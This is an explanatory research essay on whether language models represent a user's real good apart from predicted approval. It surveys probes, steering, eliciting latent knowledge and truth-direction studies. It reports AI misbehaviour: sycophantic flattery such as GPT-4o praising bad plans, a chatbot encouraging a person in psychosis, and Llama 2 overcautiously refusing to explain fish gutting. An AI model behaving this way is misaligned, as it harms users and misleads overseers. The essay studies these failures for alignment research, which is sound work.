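# Do language models represent what is good separately from what people would approve of?

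## The question and the tools used to study it

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, turn the text they process into long lists of numbers. Interpretability researchers, who study what those numbers encode, have found patterns in them that correlate with moral verdicts, human wellbeing, the tasks a model picks and how well a task is going. These findings could mean that models represent how good things are, or that they represent how much people would approve of them. The two interpretations are hard to separate because people approve of most of what is good for them.

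A man asks a chatbot about his plan to quit his job and put his savings into a shop that will almost certainly fail. An answer that praises the plan will please him but harm him. A model that processes this answer might estimate how good it is for him, and also how favourably he will judge it, which is his *predicted approval*. Here the first estimate should be low and the second high. A model might contain both estimates, only one of them, or a blend.

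A model is usually called sycophantic when it agrees with or pleases the user at the cost of accuracy or of the user's own good. OpenAI released an update with this fault in April 2025 to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* describes a user who presented a joke business idea, which the model called genius and suggested investing $30,000 in. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to the signals it trained on, and the users who tried the update before release seemed to like it. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days.

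Experiments show a similar gap. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a flattering or a non-flattering model. The people who got flattery came away about 25% more convinced that they were in the right and about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise mend things. They also rated the answers as better and trusted the model more. (Some of them may really have been in the right, so the harm is an inference, though a fair one on average.)

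Most of what people ask a chatbot is nothing like this, however. The first four rows below are the ordinary run of things.

| Answer | Good for the user? | Will he approve? |
|---|---|---|
| Finds the bug in his program | Yes | Yes |
| Explains his tax form clearly | Yes | Yes |
| Supplies code that crashes | No | No |
| Insults him and ignores the question | No | No |
| Praises his reckless business plan | No | Yes |

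Suppose a researcher collects thousands of answers like the first four, labels each one good or bad, and searches the model for a pattern that matches the labels. A pattern that tracks benefit and one that tracks approval will both match. The researcher can distinguish them only by using answers like the fifth, and ordinary data contain few of those.

### How a language model works and how developers train it

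Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. For each token, the model carries a list of numbers, typically several thousand, called its *activations*. Each layer computes something from the list and adds the result back in. The list at any depth therefore equals the token's initial encoding plus everything the layers so far have added to it (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*).

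A list of two numbers specifies a point on a plane, and a list of five thousand specifies a point in a five-thousand-dimensional space. A *direction* is a line in that space. Researchers often find that a concept corresponds roughly to a direction, so the further the activations lie along it, the more strongly the concept is present in the text.

Language models are first pre-trained to predict the next token across a huge collection of human writing, which produces a *base model*. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) compares a base model to an author, because predicting what a character will do next requires some model of what the character believes and wants. The paper calls these characters *personas*. Post-training then refines one persona, the helpful Assistant that users meet by default.

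Post-training usually starts with examples of good answers for the model to imitate. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a reward signal rates them, and the training procedure makes highly rated answers more likely. Since people cannot rate every answer, developers often train a second model, a *reward model*, on a sample of human ratings and use its scores instead. Such a model is trained to predict approval. If raters tend to like praise for bad plans, an accurate reward model will give such praise a high score.

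The finished assistant may still represent more than approval. OpenAI says it also tries to reward other things, including correctness and safety. A base model is also trained on many stories in which someone loves an idea and later loses their house because of it. Predicting such stories well plausibly requires separate estimates of what people will like and how things will turn out for them. That is a reason to look for two representations, but it isn't evidence that they exist.

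### Finding a direction and intervening on it

The commonest tool is the *linear probe*. The researcher records the activations x for many labelled examples and fits a weighted sum of them to the labels:

score = w·x + b

Here w is a list of weights, one per activation, and is itself a direction. The term w·x is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by its weight, and b is a constant that shifts the score up or down. If a probe predicts the labels of examples that weren't used to fit it, something in the activations correlates with the label.

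A simpler method needs no fitting. The *difference-in-means* direction is the average activation over the good examples minus the average over the bad ones:

d = mean(x, good) − mean(x, bad)

A probe and the difference in means can give almost exactly the same direction. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) searched GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, for a direction separating positive from negative film reviews. In the model's first layer, the two methods' directions had a cosine similarity of 99%, where 100% means they point exactly the same way.

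The difference in means and the probe direction can be about equally accurate as classifiers but differ in how much they change a model's output. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) fitted both to true and false statements about which country a city is in, using LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from Meta. They then added each direction to the activations for false statements about Spanish vocabulary. The difference in means moved the model's output 77% of the way to what it gives for true statements, while the probe direction moved it only 13%. Marks and Tegmark attribute this to the way a fitted probe adjusts its weights, w, to cancel out other features that overlap with the one of interest. This helps the probe classify examples, but w no longer lines up with the feature itself.

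*Principal component analysis* finds the directions along which a set of activations varies most, without using any labels. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) applied it to personas. They had three models play 275 characters, averaged the activations for each character, and ran the analysis on the averages. The first component had figures such as bards and ghosts at one end and reviewers and consultants at the other, with the default Assistant close to the reviewers and consultants. Lu and colleagues chose the axis's name themselves, based on where the characters fell along it.

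Two further operations change the activations while the model runs. *Steering* adds a multiple of a direction:

x + c·d

The number c sets the strength, and a negative c pushes the other way. *Ablation* removes the direction. If d has length one, then d·x measures how far x lies along d, and subtracting exactly that much leaves nothing along it:

x − d(d·x)

Tigges and colleagues did both. Steering a glowing film review towards the negative end made the model's continuations steadily more hostile. Ablating the sentiment direction cost the model 76% of its above-chance accuracy at classifying reviews. (A film review's sentiment is, of course, a record of the reviewer's approval.)

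### An example in two dimensions

Suppose a toy model has two activations per answer. The first rises with how good the answer is for the user, and the second with how much he will approve of it. In a real model, nobody has labels for what each activation tracks. The table gives invented activations for the five earlier answers, with their scores along three directions.

| Answer | Activations x | w = (1, 0) | w = (0, 1) | d = (0.6, 0.8) |
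|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the bug | (2, 1) | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Explains the tax form | (1, 3) | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Supplies code that crashes | (−2, −1) | −2 | −1 | −2 |
| Insults him | (−1, −3) | −1 | −3 | −3 |
| Praises the reckless plan | (−2, 4) | −2 | 4 | 2 |

The last column comes from the difference in means over the four ordinary answers. The two good answers average (1.5, 2) and the two bad answers average (−1.5, −2), so the difference is (3, 4). Dividing it by its length, 5, gives d = (0.6, 0.8).

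If b = 0 and any score above zero counts as good, all three directions classify the four ordinary answers correctly. One direction tracks only benefit, one only approval, and one, the difference in means, a mixture of the two. The four answers give no reason to prefer any of them. The directions disagree on the fifth answer, about the business plan. The benefit direction scores it −2, the approval direction 4, and the difference in means 2, the same score it gives to finding the bug. If the researcher adds this answer to the data and labels it bad, no choice of b lets the approval direction or the difference in means classify all five answers correctly.

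Interventions on the mixture have the same problem. Steering the fifth answer with c = −5 moves it from (−2, 4) to (−5, 0). Both numbers drop, so if the toy model stops giving that answer, either drop could be the reason. Ablating d moves the answer to (−3.2, 2.4). The score along d is now zero, but the activations still represent the answer as harmful and as welcome to the user. A model that still behaves sensibly after this ablation might therefore be relying on either estimate.

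### What a successful result shows

A successful probe shows that information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it. According to *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of the method, researchers have often drawn stronger conclusions than this from good probe performance, and the method supports some of them better than others. One such conclusion is that a simple probe, such as a linear one, picks up features the model itself relies on.

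Steering goes further by showing that changing activations along a direction can change what the model does. Barez and colleagues count this as evidence of causal influence but not as an explanation, since one intervention may change several features at once or work through a route the model doesn't normally use. Marks and Tegmark computed a direction from the difference in mean activations between likely and unlikely text, without using truth labels. Probes trained on that data did worse than chance at identifying truth where true sentences tended to be improbable. Yet adding the direction to LLaMA-2-13B's activations still moved its output on false vocabulary statements 70% of the way to "true". This may have worked because truth and probability are closely correlated for those statements, but someone who saw only the steering result could easily have called it a truth direction.

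Controls help narrow down what a direction might mean, but each rules out only the alternatives it targets. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. They had the model write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, averaged the activations for each emotion, and subtracted the average across all emotions. They also removed the main components of variation in emotionally neutral text, to filter out features unrelated to emotion. The resulting "blissful" direction correlated at 0.71 with the model's stated preferences among 64 activities, and steering with it raised the activities' preference scores. To check that the directions were not just tracking wording, they changed only the number of milligrams in a sentence about a dose of painkiller. Activations along the emotion directions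 shifted as the dose went from safe to dangerous.

That is good evidence against a wording effect. It doesn't distinguish benefit from approval, because a dangerous overdose is bad for the user and nearly everyone would disapprove of it.

### Evaluative and descriptive representations

*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes *descriptive* from *evaluative* representations. A descriptive representation encodes what a thing is like, such as an ice cream being cold, while an evaluative one encodes how good or bad the thing is. Gilg and colleagues use "evaluative" for how favourable something is to the model itself in its current context, but the term applies equally well to how good an answer is for the man with the business plan.

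Predicted approval is a descriptive property. Whether someone will be pleased is a fact about that person, much as coldness is a fact about ice cream, and a model could encode it without encoding anything as good. (This assumes that being good is not itself a matter of how people respond, which some philosophers would dispute.) But approval is unusually hard to distinguish from goodness, because the two go together in almost any ordinary set of examples. A probe meant to detect goodness could learn to detect approval instead and still appear to work, whereas a probe that had learned to detect coldness would fail on examples such as hot soup.

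Gilg and colleagues set three criteria for an evaluative representation: it should predict what the model prefers, its response to a task should change when the model's evaluation of that task changes, and steering along it should alter the model's choices. They report that their preference vector, a direction fitted to predict which tasks a model chooses, meets all three. These criteria are sensible, and a direction for coldness would normally fail them. But in a model trained to please people, a direction for predicted approval might well pass. It would predict the model's choices, its response to a task would change when the context changed what people would approve of, and steering along it would change what the model chose.

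## What it would mean for the two to differ

Whether a model represents what is good separately from what people would approve of depends partly on whose approval we mean. The man with the business plan, the public, and a wiser version of the man may all judge the same answer differently.

### Whose approval?

*Rater approval* is how favourably the particular user or grader judges an answer. Here the rater is the man, who loves the praise. *Population approval* is how favourably people in general would judge it, and most strangers who read the exchange would probably wince. *Idealised approval* is how favourably someone would judge it if they knew all the relevant facts and had thought them over. The man would be in roughly that position if he saw the shop's accounts two years from now and calmly asked himself what he had wanted from the answer.

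| Answer | Good for him? | Does he approve? | Do people in general approve? | Would he approve if informed and reflective? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praises his plan for a doomed shop | No | Yes | No | No |
| Warns him off the doomed shop | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Praises a doomed scheme that everyone currently admires | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Encourages a sound plan that everyone else thinks foolish | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

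If a direction scores the praise for the shop low and the warning high, it doesn't track the man's own approval. It might still track what most people think of flattery. Ruling that out requires cases where most people are wrong, such as the fashionable scheme. Nothing in the table separates what is good for the man from what he would approve of under ideal conditions.

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, give a formula for one way in which approval and value come apart. They describe what an AI actually did as a list of features, λ, and what the rater believes it did as another list, ε. A third list, R, holds how much the rater cares about each feature. Then:

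value = λ·R

feedback = ε·R

One of their examples is a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. People watching on video sometimes thought the hand was holding the ball when it was only in front of it, so they rated failed attempts highly. They wanted the right thing (R) but were wrong about what had happened (ε).

For the business plan, suppose the two features are how pleasant the answer is to read and what happens to the man's savings, and that he weights them R = (1, 3). The praise is pleasant and costs him his savings, so λ = (1, −1). He believes that it is pleasant and that the shop will make money, so ε = (1, 1). The value is 1 − 3 = −2 and the feedback is 1 + 3 = 4, which match the toy model's two activations for this answer. If he learned the truth about the shop, his approval would drop to −2.

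But a man who knows the shop will fail could also give the praise a score of 4 if he cared too much about pleasantness, since weights of (5, 1) give 5 − 1 = 4. More facts won't change his mind, though reflection might. Lang and Forré use the same R in both formulas, so the formulas cover mistaken beliefs but not mistaken weights. Idealised approval is supposed to correct both, which also makes it hard to label, because a researcher can check whether a shop failed but can't easily check what its owner would want after reflecting.

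Feedback may not reveal what the rater cares about. Suppose raters see only answers that they believe are either pleasant and profitable, (1, 1), or unpleasant and unprofitable, (−1, −1). Scores of 4 and −4 fit both R = (1, 3) and R = (3, 1). But for a pleasant answer that loses the savings, the first gives a value of −2 and the second gives 2. Lang and Forré prove that this ambiguity disappears if the raters' beliefs cover enough different combinations of features and the researcher knows those beliefs.

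### Three claims of rising strength

The claim that a model represents what is good separately from what people would approve of can mean several things, and evidence for a weak version of the claim is easy to mistake for evidence for a strong one.

The *decoding claim* is that a researcher can read value off the activations even after accounting for approval. In symbols, with v for value, a for approval and x for the activations:

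P(v | x, a) ≠ P(v | a)

In other words, among answers that the man would like equally well, the activations still help predict which ones are good for him. This is a fairly weak claim. A model that reads that the shop has no customers has to encode that fact somehow, and a probe can learn that "no customers" goes with "bad". The model then holds facts from which value follows, but the probe turns them into a verdict. Crude measurement can also make the claim look true when it isn't. If the researcher records approval only as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, the activations may predict value just because they contain a finer-grained estimate of approval than the label does.

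The *independence claim* is that the model estimates value and approval separately, so that changing only one leaves its estimate of the other unchanged. In the toy model, the praise had activations of (−2, 4) for value and approval. If the man's cautious sister judges it instead, the activations should become something like (−2, −3). If the man is still the judge but, unknown to him, a rich uncle has promised to cover any losses, they should become something like (3, 4). The person whose good is at stake has to stay the same throughout, because a plan that would ruin this man might be harmless to a millionaire.

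The *use claim* is that the model draws on the two estimates separately when it chooses what to do. Say the honest warning has activations of (3, −1), and the toy model picks whichever answer has the higher score:

score = m × value + n × approval

The praise scores −2m + 4n and the warning 3m − n, so the model flatters him whenever n is larger than m. If m is zero, it will flatter him even though it represents the harm. The independence claim would be true of such a model, but that wouldn't help the man. For the use claim to hold, changing the value estimate must affect the model's choices in a way that changing the approval estimate doesn't reproduce. For instance, the model might use the approval estimate when someone asks whether the man will like an answer, and the value estimate when someone asks what he should do.

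### If being good partly consists in being approved of

Some properties depend on how people respond. A joke is funny if it tends to amuse the right sort of audience in the right circumstances, and it would be odd to insist that a joke is hilarious although nobody could ever laugh at it. The philosopher Mark Johnston introduced the term "response-dependent" for concepts like this in 1989. A simple response-dependent account of welfare would be:

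x is good for a person if and only if that person would approve of x under conditions C.

If C is "right now, believing whatever they happen to believe", then flattery is good for the man and a separate value estimate has nothing to track. That is hard to accept, so such accounts usually include information and reflection in C. The right-hand side then becomes idealised approval, and people can be wrong about what is good for them. Philip Pettit defended a similar point about response-dependence in general. He argued that the responses that matter are those people give under favourable conditions, so a property can depend on responses and still turn out differently from what everyone expected.

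Someone who rejects response-dependence might accept the same formula. She would say that an informed man approves of the warning because it is good for him, while her opponent would say that it is good for him because he would approve of it if informed. Crispin Wright discussed this contrast using Plato's *Euthyphro*, in which Socrates asks whether the gods love pious acts because they are pious, or the acts are pious because the gods love them. If the formula holds in every possible case, both sides will give every answer the same label, so no probe could settle the dispute. A probe's failure to separate value from idealised approval is therefore no evidence that the model doesn't represent value.

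The predictions for other kinds of approval depend on whose judgment makes a claim true. A person's own judgment on the spot mostly determines how an olive tastes to them. The local community's judgment determines whether eating with one's hands is rude. The man's own judgment, once he is informed and has reflected, plausibly determines whether the shop is good for him. If so, a correct estimate of what is good for him should behave as follows.

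| Change | Effect on approval | Correct estimate of his good |
|---|---|---|
| He hears, falsely, that the shop made a profit last year | His approval rises | Stays put |
| Small shops come into fashion, but bring in no more customers | Population approval rises | Stays put |
| The lease contains a ruinous clause that he hasn't read | None | Falls |
| He discovers that he hates serving customers | His approval falls | Falls |

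The false report, the fashion and the lease are useful tests because people with very different theories of welfare would agree about them. If a model's estimate responds correctly in these cases, it tracks more than what the man or the public thinks today. But when the man hates serving customers, the estimate should move with his approval, since hating the work is part of what makes the shop bad for him. A researcher who expected the estimate to stay the same in that case would count a correct estimate as a failure.

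So the independence claim needs a qualification. The value estimate should stay the same when approval changes *for reasons that don't affect the person's good*. In practice, this separation will never be perfect. The man enjoys being praised, and enjoyment is presumably worth something, so even a correct estimate should rise slightly when the praise pleases him more.

### Would prediction produce an estimate of value?

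John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argued in *Alignment By Default* (2020) that training a system to predict the world would probably give it a simple representation of human values. A simulation of every molecule in a forest could predict the forest perfectly without a variable for "tree", but neural networks trained on images often have a single neuron or direction for it. Wentworth explains this by calling "tree" a *natural abstraction*, a summary of whatever about a lump of matter makes a difference far away from it. A system that can't track every molecule needs such summaries. He considers "human" another natural abstraction, and expects humans to have values in roughly the way that trees have branching patterns. He put the chance that a broad class of predictive systems ends up with a simple representation of human values at about 70%.

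In a later reply under the post, Wentworth was more cautious. He was confident that the things people care about are natural abstractions, but much less confident about human values themselves, which vary more between cultures than the idea of a tree does. A model could have clear directions for health, money, pain and pride without having one that combines them into "good for him". The emotion directions that Sofroniew and colleagues found in Claude Sonnet 4.5 are about what one would expect from this more cautious view. Directions for the separate components would be enough for the decoding claim, but the independence claim requires an actual estimate of value.

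Wentworth then considers training such a system on human feedback, which is only a proxy for what people value. If the system already has a simple embedding of human values, it can score well by using that embedding, and if the feedback is noisy, it may never learn that modelling the data-collection process would score even better. For this to work, the feedback must be good enough to single out human values but too poor to reveal how the developers collected it. Wentworth says it may be impossible to meet both conditions, and gives this part of the scenario a 10–20% chance.

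Here is an example of the window with invented numbers. Suppose a learner prefers the rule that takes the fewest bits to state and to correct for its mistakes. A rule that uses the existing embedding of values takes 10 bits to state. A rule that models the raters from scratch takes 110 bits, but it predicts their ratings better and so needs 0.05 fewer bits of correction per rating. The learner therefore prefers the values rule until there are 100 / 0.05 = 2,000 ratings, and the model of the raters after that. With very few ratings, though, it has no reason to favour the values rule over many others.

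Vanessa Kosoy's review, in the comments on *Alignment By Default*, gives the general principle that a system needs fewer labels to learn a labelling rule when the rule is simpler relative to what the system has already learned from unlabelled data. This also applies to rules about approval. In another comment, Chris Leong pointed out that a system that is very good at prediction will also have concepts of what various groups of people *say* about values. If the feedback consists of what people say, at least one of those concepts will probably fit it better than values do. In the example above, the model of the raters would then take about 10 bits to specify instead of 110, like the embedding of values, and the window would close. Wentworth basically agreed, and said this was why he expected alignment by default to fail even if he was right about natural abstractions.

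Leong's objection is about what training selects, so it doesn't show that models lack a representation of value. It also applies, almost unchanged, to interpretability research, because a linear probe learns to fit human labels using whatever the model already represents. If a model has one direction for value and another for "what annotators would say", a probe fitted to annotators' labels should favour the second wherever the two disagree. A researcher could then repeatedly find approval in a model that represents both. Leong suggested temporarily removing the concepts of what people say, since these might be easier to identify than values, but didn't have much hope that this would work.

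Methods that don't rely on human labels have a related problem. In 2026 researchers at Anthropic tested several methods on data that could be divided in two ways, with a prompt indicating which division they wanted. Whatever the prompt said, most of the methods found the more salient feature, which was political leaning on one dataset and toxicity on another. Nobody knows whether value or approval is generally more salient inside a language model, but it would be unsurprising if approval were, because people express it openly and constantly in text.

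Donald Hobson also suggested that the unit researchers had picked out in an image-generating network might stand for "green thing" rather than "tree". Wentworth answered that the network had been trained against an adversary, which would have exploited such a crude notion of a tree. Hobson agreed that the network must represent trees somewhere, but questioned whether that unit did. He also listed things that might correlate with human values in training data, such as dopamine, smiles, money in the bank and presses of a reward button. A model may well represent value and all of these, so the direction a researcher picks could stand for any of them.

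A later comment under Wentworth's post distinguished what an ideal philosopher would mean by "human values" after long reflection from what people mean by the phrase in everyday use. These correspond roughly to idealised and population approval. The everyday version is easy to learn from text but full of contradictions. The commenter doubted being able to recognise the philosopher's version even after seeing ten examples. This doubt seems fair for a complete theory of value, but it is too pessimistic for small questions. For example, it is not hard to tell whether a man whose shop has failed would have been glad of a warning, and a great deal of fiction and biography contains answers to similar questions.

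### Human simulators

Researchers have met the same difficulty with plain facts. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* come from a contest on *eliciting latent knowledge*, the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows. In the standard example, an AI predicts what a security camera will show in a room containing a diamond. A second program, the reporter, uses the AI's internal state to answer people's questions about the room. The reporter might learn to be a *direct translator*, which reports what the AI's state implies about the diamond, or a *human simulator*, which reports what a person watching the camera would believe. Both answer correctly when the camera feed is accurate. If a thief takes the diamond and feeds the camera a false picture, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is still there.

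The contest drew 197 proposals, and the Center found counterexamples to all the main kinds. Several have obvious parallels for value and approval:

- A developer could reward the reporter for being sensitive to the AI's internal state, since a human simulator ignores whatever the camera can't see. But a human simulator could use that state as a source of random numbers, and pick one of the many situations that would fit the picture.
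- A developer could penalise any reporter that is also useful for predicting human behaviour. But a reporter could contain a scrambled human simulator that is of no use for anything else.
- A developer could restrict how many activations the reporter uses. But it sometimes takes fewer activations to work out what a person will believe than to work out what is true.
- A developer could require similar situations to get similar answers. If a thief hides the theft behind a screen, and does it faster each time, a human simulator's answer flips abruptly once the screen is too quick for the camera. But the AI might store its knowledge as something like sentences, where adding the word "not" is a tiny change to the activations and a huge change to the situation.

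These counterexamples are networks that *could* exist. The Center wanted a method that would work even in the worst case, so it rejected any proposal that could conceivably fail. A researcher studying an actual model only has to find out how that model works, which should be easier.

Linear probes are also too simple to simulate a person, since they only compute a weighted sum of activations. A probe will therefore behave like a human simulator only if the model has already computed what people would think and stored the result in a form that a weighted sum can extract. This limit is less reassuring for language models than for almost any other kind of model, because predicting human writing constantly involves predicting human opinions, which gives them a reason to compute and store this information.

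The answer may differ by subject. The Center, discussing one family of proposals, expected that in practice the best solution would involve something like direct translation in some places and something more like imitating humans in others. A "goodness" direction could likewise track real benefit for computer code, where programs visibly crash, and popular opinion for diets.

### Is there anything in a base model except simulated people?

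*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar et al., 2023) suggests that it will remain hard for truth probes, at least those that work without labels, to distinguish a model's knowledge from that of a character it is simulating. A more radical view is that a base model has no knowledge of its own. Its training rewards it only for predicting what people write, so on this view it contains only simulated people, and would have estimates of what particular people think is good but no estimate of what *is* good.

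This seems too strong. In a novel, the man, his wife and his bank manager might all love the plan for the shop, while the narrator has mentioned in passing that a new road will soon bypass the town. No character thinks badly of the plan yet, so a model that tracked only the characters' opinions would predict the next chapters poorly, because the customers will stop coming whatever anyone thinks. It would do better with one record of what is happening in the story, plus a note of what each character gets wrong. It would also have less to store than if it kept a separate world for every character.

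A defender of the radical view can answer that the author's opinions decide what happens in the novel. That is a reasonable point about novels, but it doesn't apply to bankruptcy filings or hospital records, where events often disappoint everyone involved, including the person recording them.

The reply is more convincing for facts than for value. The shop's failure appears in the text, but a statement that this was bad for the man need not, and when one does, it is usually because somebody judged it so. A model might therefore track everything that happens to him without ever computing an overall estimate of how good it is for him, a possibility that Wentworth's more cautious version leaves open. But the text may well include the man's regret about the shop once he knew how it had turned out. A model that predicts this regret is predicting whether he would approve when much better informed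 than he was on the day he asked for advice. If welfare depends on idealised approval, such predictions are close to estimates of value, even though a simulated person is making the judgment.

### Is a "goodness" direction only social consensus?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares discuss a result called emergent misalignment in *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Language models trained to write flawed code also declared themselves to be Nazis and behaved badly in other ways. This suggests that models have something like a general notion of good and bad behaviour, a "goodness direction" along which training can move them either way. Yudkowsky and Soares count this as a small piece of good news but doubt that the direction matches what is actually good. It might, for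 instance, put too much weight on respecting the social consensus and too little on discovering uncomfortable truths.

As evidence, they point out that AIs have trouble with trade-offs that people find obvious. Their example is Meta's Llama 2, which refused to explain how to gut a fish, saying this was not appropriate or ethical. But the social consensus is that gutting a fish is fine, so a model that accurately tracked population approval would have answered. The refusal looks more like a crude rule about violent-sounding words, and it is also only something the model wrote, which doesn't show what the model represented. So the example supports the view that a model's notion of goodness can be badly off, but not that it errs toward consensus.

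Yudkowsky and Soares also hold the direction to a much higher standard than this question requires. They ask whether the result would be good if a superintelligence pushed the world as hard as it could along that direction. A direction could fail that test and still be distinct from approval, just as a bathroom scale can be too inaccurate for a chemist and still measure weight rather than height. But their specific suggestion could still be right, and ruling it out would require cases like the fashionable but doomed scheme.

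Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that a model can have a concept of goodness without that concept determining what it does. ChatGPT will say that nobody should egg on a person experiencing psychosis, and then egg on such a person in a long conversation. This behaviour supports keeping the use claim separate from the other two, but it is not strong evidence about which representations a model has, because it could arise in at least two ways. The model might represent the harm throughout and give it no weight, like the toy model with m = 0. Or its estimate of what is good for the person might rise as the person grows more enthusiastic, in which case the independence claim would be false as well.

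## Separating truth from popular belief

Many people think Sydney is the capital of Australia, but a researcher can confirm from official records, without asking for anyone's opinion, that it is Canberra. Because researchers can reliably label cases like this, where truth and popular belief disagree, the two are easier to separate than value and approval. Several of the methods researchers have tried on this easier problem still failed, for reasons that also matter for value.

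### Contrast-consistent search

A model trained to imitate people will pick up their mistakes, and a model trained on people's ratings may learn to make errors that the raters can't detect. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to avoid both problems by looking for truth in a model's activations without labels. Their method, *contrast-consistent search*, relies on the logical rule that if a statement is true, its negation is false. They expected few other features inside a model to follow this rule.

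The researcher writes each yes–no question in two versions, one answered "yes" (x⁺) and one answered "no" (x⁻), and records the model's activations for both. Subtracting the average activations of all the "yes" versions from each "yes" version, and doing the same for "no", removes most of the trivial difference between the two words. A linear probe then gives each version a score p between 0 and 1, which is supposed to be the probability that the version is true. Training adjusts the probe to make the following loss as small as possible, averaged over all questions:

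loss = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second term penalises probabilities close to 0.5, since a probe that always output 0.5 would otherwise have a loss of zero.

| p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
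| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |

The first two rows contain opposite answers and have the same loss, so the method doesn't determine which end of its direction is "true". Burns and colleagues took whichever end gave the higher accuracy.

Averaged over five models and ten datasets, the method answered 71.2% of questions correctly, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and 83.7% for a probe fitted with labels. When Burns and colleagues put a series of wrongly answered questions before the real one, the accuracy of a model called UnifiedQA fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the method's accuracy on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. The method seemed to find something that didn't depend on what the model was about to write.

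Farquhar and colleagues then proved that the loss doesn't single out truth at all. Take any yes–no property h of a question, such as whether it contains the letter z, and let h be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. Now set p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h. The first term is [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0. One of the two probabilities is always 0, so the second term is 0 as well. A probe for the letter z therefore gets the best possible loss, and so would a probe for popular belief. (People who believe that Sydney is the capital also disbelieve that it isn't.)

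This proves only that such probes are possible. They might not be linear, or training might still tend to find probes that track truth. So Farquhar and colleagues tested which probes training finds, mostly in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. They added "banana" to half of a set of film-review prompts and "shed" to the rest. The method's accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones dropped to chance, 50%, and many of the probes sorted the reviews perfectly by the added word.

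The next experiment comes closer to testing popular belief. The prompt described a character, Alice, as an expert on reviews whose answers everyone copies. It then gave her opinion of the review, which was randomly set to positive or negative. Contrast-consistent search and two other label-free methods recovered Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment.

Farquhar and colleagues admit that a more mundane explanation fits equally well. The two versions of each prompt end in "positive" and "negative". To recover Alice's opinion, a probe has to give a version a high score exactly when its last word matches the word the prompt attributed to her. The probe might therefore be detecting only that a word is repeated.

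A third experiment is harder to explain away like this, because Alice never states an opinion on the text in question. In the prompt, she sorts texts by topic correctly, except that she always gives the wrong answer for companies because she dislikes capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the contrast-consistent probes gave the answer Alice would have given, and the others gave the right one. These probes differed only in their random starting weights. The other label-free methods mostly got the topic right.

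A probe fitted to correct labels worked well in all of these experiments, so the truth was in the activations, but the label-free methods had no way to distinguish it from everything else. Farquhar and colleagues expect later methods with stricter consistency rules to have the same problem, because a simulated character's beliefs are also roughly consistent.

### True text and probable text

If labels are available, they still need to distinguish truth from alternatives such as plausibility, since true sentences are usually also more probable as text. In Marks and Tegmark's datasets, the correlation between truth and the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B gave the text was 0.85 for statements about which country a city is in and 0.95 for statements about Spanish vocabulary.

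Inserting the word "not" reverses this. After "The city of Paris is not in", the country that the model rates most probable is France, which makes the sentence false. The correlation for negated city statements was −0.63, and for negated vocabulary statements it was −0.89. A probe for probable text should therefore do badly on negations, which explains the worse-than-chance results of the probes that Marks and Tegmark fitted to likely and unlikely text. (That text consisted of 10,000 non-factual snippets, each ending in either the most likely next token or the 100th most likely.)

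Probes fitted to truth did much better. In the two larger models, probes fitted only to "larger than" and "smaller than" comparisons, such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", were over 95% accurate on statements about Spanish vocabulary. The two datasets have little in common except that both contain true and false statements.

Marks and Tegmark used only simple, uncontroversial statements, so most people would accept the true ones. They say that their results can't distinguish truth from what is widely believed or what educated people believe. A direction that represented whether most people would accept a statement would have passed all their tests. It would wrongly classify "Sydney is the capital of Australia" as true, but their datasets contained no popular mistakes like this.

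### How far truth directions generalise

More recent work has found that truth directions generalise quite widely but fail in some important cases. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) fitted probes to five kinds of true and false statement: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds, and descriptions of conduct that people generally recognise as ethical or unethical. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen true example above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. In Llama-3.3-70B, a probe fitted to any one kind worked well on the other four.

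The same probes failed on sycophantic answers. Ying and colleagues recorded the model's answers to science and mathematics questions, then asked again with an added biography in which the user claimed relevant expertise and named a preferred answer. They counted a switch to the user's answer as a lie. Probes fitted to the five kinds of truth scored only about 0.55 at telling these lies from honest answers.

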